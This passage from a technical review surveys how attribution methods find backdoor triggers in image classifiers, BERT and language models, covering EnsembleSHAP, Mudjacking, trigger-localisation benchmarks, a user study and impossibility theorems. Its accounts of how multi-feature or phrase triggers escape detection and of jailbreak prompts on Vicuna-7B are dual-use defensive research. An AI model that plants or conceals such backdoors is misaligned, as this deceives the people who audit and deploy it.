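For text, an analyst can calculate each word's contribution, delete the highest-ranked words and run the classifier again. *EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) applies this to classifiers that already use random deletion as a defence. Such a classifier makes many copies of a text and hides most of the words in each. An ordinary model, called the base model, labels every copy, and the classifier outputs the most common label. A few trigger words affect only the copies in which they remain visible.

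EnsembleSHAP reuses these votes. If the text has d words, the contribution of word i to the winning label is

φᵢ = (1/d) × share of the copies containing word i that voted for the winning label

Suppose a review has 20 words, one of them a trigger, and each copy shows four of the words. The base model outputs "positive" for every copy that shows the trigger and for 40% of the others. A fifth of the copies show the trigger, so the share of positive votes is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52, and "positive" wins. The trigger's contribution is 1/20 = 0.05. For each other word, 3 in 19 of the copies that show it also show the trigger, so about 49.5% of the copies with that word get a "positive" vote, and its contribution is about 0.025. The 20 contributions add up to 0.52, the share of positive votes.

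This is a form of completeness that applies to votes instead of the score. No contribution can be negative, so a word that makes the winning label less likely still gets a small positive contribution. In this example, the trigger alone decided the result, but its contribution is only twice that of an ordinary word. The ranking of the words is therefore more informative than the sizes of their contributions.

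Wang and Jia prove that their ranking matches the ranking by exact Shapley values for the same vote. Estimating those values directly might take a million runs of the base model (1,000 altered versions of a text, with 1,000 copies of each). EnsembleSHAP needs no runs beyond those for the vote and adds about 0.03 seconds.

The base model in the tests was BERT, fine-tuned on texts with hidden words. The defence made 1,000 copies of each text and hid 80% of the words in each copy. The table shows recall, the share of the trigger words that ranked among the top five words, for texts in which a backdoor trigger had made the vote come out wrong. SST-2 contains short film reviews, IMDB contains longer ones, and AG News contains news items.

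| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnsembleSHAP | 0.975 | 0.892 | 0.929 |
| Shapley values | 0.904 | 0.491 | 0.872 |
| LIME | 0.247 | 0.037 | 0.122 |

The comparison is not fully direct because Wang and Jia used EnsembleSHAP to explain the vote but, to save computation, calculated the Shapley values and LIME explanations for the base model. The base model processes the whole text at once and may rely on different words than the vote does. Exact Shapley values for the vote would have produced the same ranking as exact EnsembleSHAP contributions, so the gap on IMDB does not show that Shapley values are worse at finding triggers. The gap was also much smaller on the two collections of shorter texts.

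Precision on IMDB was 0.535, so slightly more than half of the five highest-ranked words belonged to the trigger. Precision and recall together imply about three trigger words per text, so even a perfect ranking would have included about two harmless words in the top five. An analyst who doesn't know how many trigger words there are would have to test each candidate separately, for example by inserting it into other texts.

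A label change after deleting the highest-ranked words is weaker evidence of a trigger, because deleting such words can also change the label of a clean text. The next table gives the share of texts whose label changed after Wang and Jia deleted the top 10% of words.

| Data set | Clean texts | Triggered texts |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 36.5% | 40.0% |
| IMDB | 60.0% | 81.0% |
| AG News | 17.5% | 73.5% |

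A changed label is informative on AG News but almost useless on SST-2. One reason may be that removing 10% of a 20-word excerpt removes only two words, which leaves part of a three-word trigger.

If an attacker changes the winning label by altering a limited number of words, EnsembleSHAP can also calculate a guaranteed minimum for how many of those words appear among the highest-ranked ones. The attacker can influence only the copies in which an altered word is visible, so changing the outcome of the vote tends to raise the contributions of the altered words. The guaranteed minimum falls as the attacker alters more words, and it can be zero.

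The vote can hide a phrase trigger from the analyst. If the base model responds only when three particular words appear together, and each copy shows a fifth of the words, less than 1% of the copies show all three. The backdoor therefore has almost no effect on the vote, which protects the user but leaves little for EnsembleSHAP to detect. The base model would still be dangerous to anyone who used it without the vote.

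### Larger language models

Wang and Jia also applied EnsembleSHAP to Vicuna-7B, a language model that generates text. The attacks were jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to make a model answer harmful requests, so there was no planted trigger. The defence hid 40% of the words in each of 500 copies of a prompt and checked how many copies the model refused to answer. Wang and Jia then used EnsembleSHAP to find the words of the harmful request within the longer prompt. For three types of jailbreak, its ten highest-ranked words included 58%, 38% and 29% of those words. LIME found 58%, 28% and 29%, so EnsembleSHAP had a clear advantage on only one type. Both methods need only the prompts and the model's responses.

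*Mudjacking* (Liu, Reiter and Gong, 2024) uses contributions to find triggers in foundation models such as BERT and CLIP. Such a model turns a text or image into a list of numbers, called a feature vector, which other developers use to build classifiers. A backdoor in the foundation model can therefore affect many classifiers. The foundation model has no classes of its own, so there is no class score to explain.

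The method begins when a user reports a misclassified input, along with a correctly classified one from the same class. The two should have similar feature vectors, but a trigger in the first input moves its vector away. Liu and colleagues calculate which words or pixels contribute most to the difference between the vectors and treat these as the trigger. They then adjust the model's weights to give the two reported inputs similar vectors, preserve the vectors of clean inputs, and keep the suspected trigger from changing a clean input's vector much when added to it.

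Only someone who holds the foundation model's weights can make the repair, so this method requires much more access than EnsembleSHAP. Someone must also notice a misclassified input first. Liu and colleagues tested the method on eleven data sets and report that, after the repair, classifiers classified triggered inputs almost as accurately as clean ones. The repair also corrected ordinary mistakes unrelated to a backdoor, so a successful repair doesn't prove that the highest-ranked words were a planted trigger.

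## How often explanations find a known trigger

Many of these defences depend on an attribution method to locate the trigger. Researchers can measure how often a method succeeds on a backdoored classifier, because they chose the trigger and can confirm that adding it changes the label and removing it changes the label back. A correct explanation of the changed label should therefore assign most of the contribution to the trigger. They can't check explanations of an ordinary classifier this way, because nobody knows which features really determine its output.

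Testing with a known trigger also avoids the unnatural images that deletion tests create. The experimenter who stamped the trigger onto an image still has the original, so they can restore its pixels instead of leaving the area blank.

The experimenter knows where the trigger is, but not which parts of it the network uses. If a network recognises a yellow square trigger by one corner, an explanation that highlights only that corner is correct but looks incomplete compared with the whole square.

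### Scoring an explanation against the trigger

In *What Do You See?*, Lin, Lee and Celik (2020) draw a rectangle around the area that an explanation highlights most and compare it with the trigger. Their first score is intersection over union, the area inside both the rectangle and the trigger divided by the area inside at least one of them. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the two don't overlap.

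The same overlap can describe very different results. Suppose the trigger is a square of 20 × 20 pixels. A 40 × 40 rectangle that contains it has an overlap of 400/1,600 = 0.25, and a 10 × 10 rectangle inside it has an overlap of 100/400 = 0.25. Restoring the original pixels in the large rectangle removes the whole trigger, but restoring those in the small one leaves three quarters of it.

The recovering rate separates these cases by measuring the share of images that get their true label back after the experimenter restores the original pixels inside the rectangle. Lin and colleagues also report the share of pixels that still differ from the original image after this restoration. A rectangle around the entire image would score very well on both measures, so only the overlap penalises an explanation that highlights too much.

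Other scores use single pixels instead of a rectangle. Trigger recall is the share of the trigger's pixels that are among the highest-ranked k% of the image. A second score is the sum of the absolute contributions inside the trigger divided by the total for the image. If the absolute contributions add up to 6 inside the trigger and 2 outside it, this score is 75%. The second score depends on the sizes of the contributions, whereas recall depends only on their ranking.

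### Seven methods on 36 backdoored networks

Lin and colleagues planted triggers in three types of image network (VGG-16, ResNet-50 and AlexNet) trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Half of the 36 backdoored networks had one target label and a grey square trigger with sides of 20, 40 or 60 pixels. The other half had eight target labels, each with its own trigger, and the triggers differed in colour, shape or texture. The trigger was either always in the bottom right corner or in a random place. The tests used 100 images.

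Four of the seven attribution methods use gradients: the size of the plain gradient, guided backpropagation (which sets negative gradients to zero during the backward pass), Grad-CAM, and guided Grad-CAM (which multiplies the previous two maps). The other three change the input and observe the output: LIME, occlusion (which slides a window across the image), and feature ablation (which alters fixed blocks of pixels). The table shows the published results averaged over the 18 networks of each kind.

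| Method | Overlap, one target | Recovering rate, one target | Overlap, eight targets | Recovering rate, eight targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.46 | 74% | 0.42 | 78% |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.49 | 73% | 0.48 | 63% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.31 | 60% | 0.29 | 68% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.51 | 74% | 0.53 | 66% |
| Occlusion | 0.37 | 58% | 0.51 | 87% |
| Feature ablation | 0.40 | 71% | 0.44 | 82% |
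| LIME | 0.43 | 82% | 0.34 | 97% |

LIME has the best recovering rate, and Lin and colleagues conclude that it alone reveals the entire trigger. However, it often highlights far more than the trigger. For triggers that differed in shape, its overlap was between 0.13 and 0.18. If a rectangle contains the whole trigger, an overlap of 0.17 means the rectangle is about six times as large as the trigger. Such a rectangle is good enough for removing the trigger, but an analyst would still have to work out which part of it mattered.

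The type of network mattered as much as the method. On ResNet-50 with the smallest corner trigger, Grad-CAM had an overlap of 0.16 and a recovering rate of 100%. On VGG-16 with the medium corner trigger, the overlap was similar, at 0.17, but the recovering rate was 13%. Grad-CAM highlighted a large area that covered the trigger on ResNet-50, but only a small part of the trigger on VGG-16.

Large triggers were often harder to remove. On VGG-16 with a corner trigger, the gradient's recovering rate fell from 73% for the smallest square to 24% for the largest, and LIME's fell from 98% to 60%. The gradient highlighted only the edges of the large squares, and the rest of each square was enough to produce the target label. This is a problem for defences such as Februus that erase only the highlighted area.

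Some results reflect the set-up more than the methods. Occlusion and feature ablation work with fixed steps or blocks, so they did better when the trigger was always in the same corner. On ResNet-50 with the largest square, occlusion had a recovering rate of 92% with the trigger in the corner and 15% with it in random positions. The rectangle also had to enclose everything an edge detector found in the explanation, so one stray bright spot could make it much larger.

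### The BackX benchmark

*Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) sets out four "fidelity criteria" for a trustworthy test. The test should leave the model unchanged, use inputs that resemble the training data, have a verifiable correct answer, and use a score that reacts to small errors in the contributions. Deleting pixels violates the second criterion, and retraining the network on the altered images violates the first. Yang and colleagues give their own benchmark, BackX, 3.5 out of 4 and the alternatives between 2 and 3, using criteria they wrote themselves.

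BackX restores the highest-ranked k% of an image's pixels and checks whether the network still outputs the attacker's class. It also measures how far the scores move back towards their original values:

Δ_target = (target score when restored − target score when clean) / (target score when triggered − target score when clean)

Δ_true = (true-class score when restored − true-class score when triggered) / (true-class score when clean − true-class score when triggered)

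Suppose the trigger raises the score of the attacker's class from 2 to 12 and lowers the score of the true class from 10 to 5. After the restoration, the attacker's class scores 4 and the true class scores 7. Δ_target is the fraction of the rise that remains, 2/10 = 0.2, and Δ_true is the fraction of the drop that is recovered, 2/5 = 0.4. The benchmark combines them as Δ_true² + (1 − Δ_target)², which gives 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.80 here. A full restoration would give 2. Yang and colleagues include the true class because a method could pick pixels that lower the attacker's score but aren't part of the trigger.

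One study tested nine explanation methods on CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and ImageNet. The triggers were either a half-transparent pattern or an invisible pattern that differed from image to image. Methods based on gradients or on Integrated Gradients generally located the trigger better than Grad-CAM and a related method. Gradient methods did best on CIFAR-10. Methods based on Integrated Gradients did best on traffic signs, and their results varied less across data sets. All nine methods were better at lowering the attacker's class than at restoring the true one.

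The ranking depends on the settings used for each method. Gradient methods did better when the sign of the contributions was ignored, and Grad-CAM did better when it explained the probability instead of the score. Yang and colleagues used the benchmark to choose these settings for each group of methods, then ranked the methods on the same benchmark. The results therefore show roughly what each method can do with well-chosen settings, but an auditor without a known trigger can't choose settings this way.

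BackX leaves out LRP and DeepLIFT because, according to Yang and colleagues, they violate basic axioms. It also leaves out LIME, SHAP and occlusion, partly because they require a lot of computation. The test by Lin and colleagues includes LIME but not LRP or Integrated Gradients, so the two studies don't show which of these methods finds triggers best. In both studies, Grad-CAM alone locates triggers poorly, and combining it with a finer map helps.

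A more visible trigger was not easier to locate, perhaps because the network can learn it with only small changes to its weights. Varying the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 10% also had little effect on how easily the trigger was located. This suggests that a low poisoning rate does not necessarily weaken the trigger's contribution once the backdoor works, although it leaves fewer triggered cases to examine.

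Restoring the label is weak evidence that an explanation found the trigger when the trigger is fragile. Yang and colleagues excluded ImageNet from the test with invisible triggers because restoring even randomly chosen pixels disabled the attack, so a useless explanation would have scored well.

### Triggers that depend on their surroundings

A trigger may work only in combination with other parts of an image. In *Xplain*, Kumari, Pegoraro and colleagues (2024) give the example of a small patch that changes a network's label from "tree" to "forest" in the top right corner but not in the bottom right. They report that Integrated Gradients and three of its variants mark the patch as important even in the bottom right.

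Such triggers make the known answer less clear. Take the score

s = 4 × ReLU(t + c − 1) − 2

where t is the trigger and c is the surrounding pattern it needs, each present (1) or absent (0). The score is +2 if both are present and −2 otherwise, so removing either one disables the backdoor. With a reference of zeros, Integrated Gradients assigns 2 to each. Only half of the contribution lies inside the trigger, and a score based on the trigger's region would count the other half as an error. But the explanation describes the network correctly.

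In this small example, Integrated Gradients also gives the trigger a contribution of zero when c is absent. An image network is harder to explain because the usual reference is a black image rather than the same picture without the patch. A bright patch can therefore get a contribution for differing from black, even if removing it would not change the label.

Kumari and colleagues change Integrated Gradients by adding random noise to the points between the reference and the image, and by adding the reference a second time. The contributions then sum to the score difference for an altered input, not for the original image, so the method loses completeness in its usual sense. In a deletion test on ResNet-152, where lower is better, their method scored 10.7%, compared with 23.4% for Integrated Gradients and 11.5% for the best of the variants. This test measures how well the ranking predicts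 the network's output, not how often the method finds a trigger.

Their most useful idea for testing is to include decoys. They trained networks on images with several kinds of patches, of which only certain combinations changed the label. A method that highlights anything conspicuous would overlap well with the real trigger, but it would also highlight the decoys, showing that it got a good score for the wrong reason.

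### When the auditor does not know the trigger

An auditor usually has to find a trigger without knowing what it looks like or whether there is one. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this harder problem with planted spurious signals in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained a small network and a ResNet-50 to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognise dog breeds. The signals were a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, and a blurred background.

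The researchers added the signal to training images of one class and left all labels unchanged, so the set-up resembles a clean-label backdoor. They added the signal to test images that the network had assigned to other classes. If the network moved more than 85% of these images to the class with the signal, they called the model spurious. They called a model normal if none of the three signals changed the network's prediction for more than 10% of the images.

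The researchers compared explanations using a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images. As a rule of thumb, they treated values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and more than 0.75 as high. When the images contained the tag, explanations of the spurious hand model scored 0.65 to 0.81 against an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. An analyst who suspected the tag could therefore have confirmed the suspicion.

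For the blurred background, the similarity was only 0.13 to 0.35 across the three tasks. A blur is a property of a whole area, so even an accurate map would show the analyst which area affects the network's output but not what the network responds to there. Another table in the appendix lists values of 0.49 to 0.92 for blur in the hand model, under a different label that appears to refer to the same measure, but the low values fit the conclusions in the text.

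Adebayo and colleagues compared explanations of spurious and normal models on clean images, to imitate an auditor who has no images with the signal. For the hand models trained with a tag, the similarity was 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four methods and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. They conclude that the methods do not reveal an unknown signal. The 0.75 supports this directly, since the two models' explanations look alike. The lower values are harder to interpret. Those explanations did differ, but two normal models can also produce different explanations, and an auditor with only one model has no normal version to compare it with.

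Cardozo, Montero and colleagues (2022) say in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that existing evaluations of this kind have serious weaknesses. They also compare explanations of spurious and normal models, but argue that some explanations contain information about an unknown signal and call for new techniques to use it. That information would not yet help an auditor who has only one model and inspects its heatmaps by eye.

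An unknown trigger is easier to find if the data contain it, as they did for the source tag on the horse pictures and the TTL triggers. Adebayo and colleagues advise computing contributions on inputs that contain the suspected signal, and for the class it leads to. Clustering a large set of benign predictions can meet both conditions by chance, but a handful of clean examples cannot.

### False alarms on clean models

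Adebayo and colleagues also added the tag to images and explained the decisions of models that did not use the tag. The table shows how closely the explanations resembled a map of the tag alone.

| Task | Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | Uses the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| | Does not use it | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
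| Knees | Uses the tag | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| | Does not use it | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Dogs | Uses the tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| | Does not use it | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The differences are small, and for the plain gradient on dogs the order is reversed. Part of the similarity may come from large areas that are blank in both maps, so the absolute values are hard to judge. But the comparison between models is enough to show that an analyst who saw the tag highlighted in a dog picture would have learned little about whether the model relied on it.

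These results also weaken the evidence from tests that use only backdoored models. A method's explanations can overlap heavily with the trigger partly because the trigger is a sharp, unusual shape. To rule this out, an experimenter would also have to explain a clean model's decisions on the same images with the same trigger.

### A study with 200 users

People may notice things that a similarity score doesn't capture, so Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants to judge dog classifiers. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Only some participants learned in advance that the model might rely on spurious signals. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

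| Participants saw | Not warned, normal model | Not warned, spurious model | Warned, normal model | Warned, spurious model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, no group clearly rejected the spurious models. Heatmaps lowered the median rating from 4 with predictions alone to 3, a result Adebayo and colleagues mark as statistically significant. But 3 is a neutral rating, which does not count as a detection, and warning the participants did not lower it further.

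Only participants who were warned and given concept scores rejected the spurious models. These scores come from TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. To test for a tag, the user must first think of it and collect pictures of tags, so TCAV can't find a signal that the user doesn't already suspect. A related method proposes concepts automatically by cutting images into segments. In a test by Adebayo and colleagues, it isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for stripes or blur.

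### Randomised models

An earlier study, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), tested explanations without any planted signal. It replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, or trained the network on random labels, and compared the resulting explanations with those for the normally trained network. A heatmap that stays the same when the weights are random cannot explain what the network learned. Lin and colleagues cite its finding that some methods produce similar maps for a normal network and for one trained on randomised data.

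Adebayo and colleagues note in their 2022 paper that several studies found this insensitivity in methods that keep only positive terms as they work backward through the network. Guided backpropagation is one of these methods, which may explain why its maps came closest to the known tag but were also the most similar between spurious and normal models. If its maps mostly trace the visible shapes in an image, they will include a visible trigger for any network. The z⁺ rule of LRP also keeps only positive terms, so an analyst who uses it to look for triggers should run the same check.

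Yang and colleagues object that randomising the weights changes the function the method is supposed to explain. If the explanation then changes unexpectedly, it is unclear whether the method or the new function is responsible. This limits what one can infer about the quality of an explanation, but it matters less for the basic check, which requires only that two very different networks get different explanations. However, the check is easy to pass, since even a method that generated random noise from the network's weights would pass it without ever finding a trigger.

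### Whether the results apply to ordinary models

A backdoored network may be easier to explain than an ordinary one, because the attacker has trained it to let one small pattern override everything else. An ordinary network usually combines many weak clues. So a method could find the trigger reliably and still explain normal predictions or subtle spurious correlations poorly.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have found differences between the hidden layers of backdoored and ordinary networks. They still consider backdoored networks suitable for testing explanations of the output, partly because accuracy on clean images barely changes, falling from 94.3% to 92.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 72.4% to 71.7% on ImageNet. But two networks with similar accuracy can use different features, and Yang and colleagues leave the effect of the hidden-layer differences to future work.

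The objection is less serious if the goal is to find backdoors, because the test networks resemble the ones the analyst is looking for. But a method that finds one kind of trigger may not find another. According to Adebayo and colleagues, a comparable study of text classifiers found that the best attribution method depended on the task, the data and the planted signal. For network traffic, Høyheim and colleagues planted only two TTL triggers, which is too few to estimate how often their procedure would succeed.

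## What a dominant feature does and does not show

Høyheim and colleagues knew that the top-ranked TTL features were triggers because they had planted them. An analyst with an unfamiliar detector sees only a cluster of benign predictions in which, say, a TTL_max of 66 outweighs every other feature. Høyheim and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure cannot distinguish a backdoor from strong overfitting or from correlations between features. A classifier can also have a backdoor even if no single feature dominates its benign predictions.

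### Different causes, same contributions

Several histories could lead a classifier to treat a TTL_max of 66 as harmless:

| What happened | Labels of the flows with TTL_max 66 |
|---|---|
| An attacker set the value in attack flows and relabelled them as benign | Wrong |
| A backup device with an unusual starting TTL sends only harmless traffic | Right |
| The people who built the data set recorded some harmless traffic through different equipment | Right |
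| A few flows happened to have this value and were all harmless, and the network memorised it | Right |
| A labelling script overlooked one attacking machine, which used an unusual starting TTL | Wrong |

An attacker and a faulty script could produce identical training records. Training on either set in the same way would then produce identical networks, with the same feature contributions and clusters, and inserting the suspect value into other flows would have the same effect. The analyst therefore could not tell from the network alone whether someone had planted the pattern.

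Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) make a similar argument about images in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet and did not change the labels. The trained model was then more likely to predict "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else. Each altered training image was fairly plausible, because a cat can wear a hat and the label was correct.

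Some triggers don't require any tampering. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball". Khaddaj and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that antlers make a CIFAR-10 classifier more likely to predict "deer". They conclude that trigger detection is ill-defined unless the defender assumes something about the data or the attack.

This doesn't mean that detection is hopeless. It means that every method has an assumption that can fail:

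| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples separate inside the network | An attacker who knows the defence can make them overlap |
| The trigger is small or has a certain shape | A hat is neither small nor a fixed pattern |
| Poisoned examples do not improve accuracy on clean ones | Some clean-label examples do |
| Useful natural patterns are more common than poisoned examples | Many useful patterns are rare |

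Clustering contributions relies on a version of the separation assumption.

### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest pattern

Khaddaj and colleagues propose to assume that the trigger is the strongest pattern in the training data. They call any pattern that an example either has or lacks a feature, so a hat counts as one feature even though it covers many pixels. Let g(m) be the average output for examples with the pattern after training on m other examples that have it, where a higher output means a more confident prediction of the given label. The pattern's strength is

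g(m + 1) − g(m)

If adding a 51st example to the training data raises the average output from 1.0 to 1.2, the strength at m = 50 is 0.2.

A successful backdoor must be strong at some number of poisoned training examples. The model rarely gives triggered inputs the attacker's label when trained without poisoned examples and usually does when trained with all of them, so the output must rise steeply somewhere in between. If another pattern were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no reason to single out the weaker one.

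To measure strength, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 models on random halves of a poisoned CIFAR-10 data set. For each image, they fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's output on that image based on which other images were in its training data. They then searched for groups of images that strongly supported one another's labels, removed the 10% of images that appeared most often in such groups, and trained a new model. The table shows accuracy on triggered images in four of the eight experiments. ISPL is an earlier defence that assumes poisoned examples do not improve accuracy on clean ones.

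| Labels | Share poisoned | No defence | Activation clustering | ISPL | Strongest pattern removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | 1.5% | 19.90% | 19.68% | 86.15% | 85.06% |
| Changed | 5% | 10.67% | 10.82% | 85.18% | 83.72% |
| Unchanged | 5% | 41.89% | 51.05% | 86.11% | 84.79% |
| Unchanged, simpler attack | 10% | 52.08% | 56.78% | 71.27% | 84.66% |

The new method worked in all eight experiments, but ISPL had higher accuracy on triggered images in six of them. Removing the images also lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

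The assumption failed in one experiment with 5% poisoning. A random half of the data still contained so many poisoned images that adding one more made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. Training on random 30% subsets fixed this. The problem resembles that of the saturated trigger, whose slope coefficient is zero.

Even when the assumption holds, the strongest pattern may occur naturally in the data. All eight experiments used poisoned data, and the method would remove the same share of images from a clean data set. A strong pattern in this sense also differs from a dominant contribution, because strength measures how the model changes with its training data, while a contribution describes a finished model. For example, a port number could contribute heavily to benign predictions because a hundred thousand training flows support it, although adding one more would barely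 change the model.

### Evidence from outside the model

The origin of the data can sometimes settle the question. Høyheim and colleagues mention that an attacker could host a poisoned copy of a data set on a site that imitates the original. If the flows with a TTL_max of 66 appear only in the operator's copy and not in the publisher's, someone added or altered them after publication. If both copies contain them, the publisher or a labelling company may have planted them, or they may have arisen by accident during recording.

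Checking labels can separate dirty-label poisoning from harmless regularities. The analyst draws a random sample of training flows with the suspect value and compares their labels with other evidence, such as packet recordings or the logs of the attacking machines. If a tenth of these flows are mislabelled, a sample of 50 has only a 0.5% chance of containing no wrong label. The analyst should also check flows with other values, because a similar error rate everywhere would suggest careless labelling rather than a trigger. Errors at only one value could come from either an attacker or a faulty script. Clean-label poisoning remains possible even if all the labels are correct.

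Subject knowledge helps explain why a feature should matter. A network specialist can explain why port 53 matters, but has no comparable reason to treat a TTL_max of 66 as a sign of harmless traffic. Høyheim and colleagues expect analysts to recognise that a model that decides only by TTL is abnormal. But people can miss such signs, as most participants in the dog-classifier study did when they saw only heatmaps.

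If changing the TTL makes attacks pass as benign, the operator should fix the detector even if its dependence on the TTL is accidental, because anyone who discovers the weakness can use it. The cause matters more when the operator is deciding whether to trust the supplier's other data and models.

### A trigger that needs several features

No feature may dominate if the backdoor responds only to a combination. Suppose it requires k features to have particular values, and let tᵢ be 1 if feature i has its trigger value and 0 otherwise. The backdoor adds this term to the score:

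M × ReLU(t₁ + t₂ + … + tₖ − (k − 1))

If all k values are present, the sum inside the ReLU is 1 and the score rises by M. If any value is missing, the sum is at most 0 and the term adds nothing.

If every tᵢ is 0 in the reference input, each of the k features has a Shapley value of M/k. The score changes only when the last of these features receives its trigger value, and each feature comes last in 1/k of the possible orders.

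Integrated Gradients gives the same result. At point α on the line from the reference to the triggered record, the sum inside the ReLU is kα − (k − 1). It is positive only on the last 1/k of the line, where the slope for each feature is M, so the average slope over the whole line is M/k.

Gradient × input uses only the slope at the triggered record. That slope is M for every feature, so each contributes M. The contributions add up to kM, and an intercept of −(k − 1)M brings the total back to M. The table shows the results for M = 8.

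| k | Each feature, Shapley values or Integrated Gradients | Each feature, gradient × input | Intercept, gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | −8 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | −24 |
| 8 | 1 | 8 | −56 |
| 40 | 0.2 | 8 | −312 |

An analyst who uses Shapley values or Integrated Gradients could find an eight-feature trigger hard to see. Each trigger feature would have a squared difference of 1 between the clusters, so packet count, port and duration would all rank above the trigger features in the invented ranking of eight flows. The triggered flows might still form a cluster, because the eight contributions are the same every time. But the trigger would affect a flow's position less than a one-feature trigger would, because the eight contributions have a combined length of M/√k, or about 2.8 instead of 8.

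Gradient × input would rank all eight features at the top, but it would overstate their joint effect. Their contributions add up to 64, whereas resetting all eight lowers the score by only 8, the same as resetting any one of them. As before, a trigger value encoded as 0 would have a contribution of 0.

The choice of reference matters even more for an eight-feature trigger than for a single-feature one. If the trigger's values are common, an ordinary flow used as the reference may already have six of them. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients then give those six features a contribution of 0 and the other two a contribution of 4 each. The analyst would see two prominent features, but inserting only those two values into other attacks would usually have no effect.

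An analyst who has a triggered flow can find all eight features by resetting them one at a time, because each reset disables the backdoor. Without a triggered flow, the analyst would have to guess the right combination and insert it into a known attack.

### What trained networks learn instead

A trained network may not follow this formula. Under gradient × input, the formula predicts that each of two trigger features contributes as much as a single one would. The contributions in the two-feature TTL experiment were smaller, which would fit better with a network that added the effects of the two values.

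Language models can fall between these two cases. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) tested a three-word trigger on short film reviews. The full phrase worked 99.23% of the time, and one of its words alone worked 20.94%. If the model strictly required the full phrase, the single word would have no effect, though some of its successes may be ordinary classification errors. The study contrasts this with image networks, where part of a trigger often works well.

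The learned trigger can also be simpler or broader than the attacker intended. In an experiment from *Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering* (2021), networks meant to require two signals learned to rely on only one. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted ones also set off backdoors in language models. An analyst may therefore find a feature that activates the backdoor but was not part of the intended trigger.

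A backdoor can require several features to be present at once. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, trained language models to respond only when all of the chosen strings, up to ten, appeared in a text. Planting the backdoor took more training examples as the number of strings grew.

Other measurements may reveal a backdoor that contributions miss. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) studied ten attacks on image classifiers, measuring how much each trigger changed the image, how clearly triggered images separated inside the network, and how strongly the backdoor was concentrated in particular parts of it. Attacks that were inconspicuous by one measure often stood out by another. Two attacks with nearly invisible triggers, for example, still left traces inside the networks.

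Tajalli and colleagues warn that an attack may look inconspicuous because it failed. One adaptive attack succeeded on only 30.1% of CIFAR-10 images at a poisoning rate of 5%. They didn't measure per-feature contributions, so their study doesn't show how often contributions would miss a working backdoor. They also point out that no finite set of checks can cover every way of detecting a backdoor.

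### Impossibility theorems for contributions

Contributions can also fail to describe how a model responds to a feature, whether or not the model has a backdoor. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are complete and linear, which include SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Linear here means that if the score is a sum of one function per feature, each feature's contribution depends only on that feature's function.

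For example, suppose a score depends only on a feature t, which is 0 in the reference and 1 in the record. By completeness, t's contribution must equal the difference between the two scores, whatever values the function takes in between.

| Score | Contribution of t | Effect of a small increase in t at the record |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × ReLU(t) − 8 × ReLU(t − 0.5) | 4 | None |
| 8 × ReLU(t − 0.5) | 4 | Score rises |
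| 16 × ReLU(t) − 24 × ReLU(t − 0.5) | 4 | Score falls |
| −8 × ReLU(t) + 16 × ReLU(t − 0.5) | 0 | Score rises |

A contribution of 4 is compatible with any local behaviour, and a contribution of 0 does not mean that the feature is irrelevant. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general version. For any contribution and any behaviour near the record, some model has both, provided that two conditions hold:

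1. The feature can vary continuously around the record, and at least some of the reference data lie outside the range of values in question.
2. The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the given local behaviour with simple piecewise linear functions elsewhere. Reasonably large ReLU networks satisfy this condition.

It follows that a rule based only on the contribution cannot reliably tell whether the model is sensitive to the feature. If the rule recognises every sensitive model with a probability of at least 90%, there are insensitive models that it wrongly flags about 90% of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues express this as

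specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where sensitivity is the lowest detection rate over all sensitive models and specificity is the lowest rate of correct acquittals over all insensitive ones. Ignoring the model and guessing at random achieves equality.

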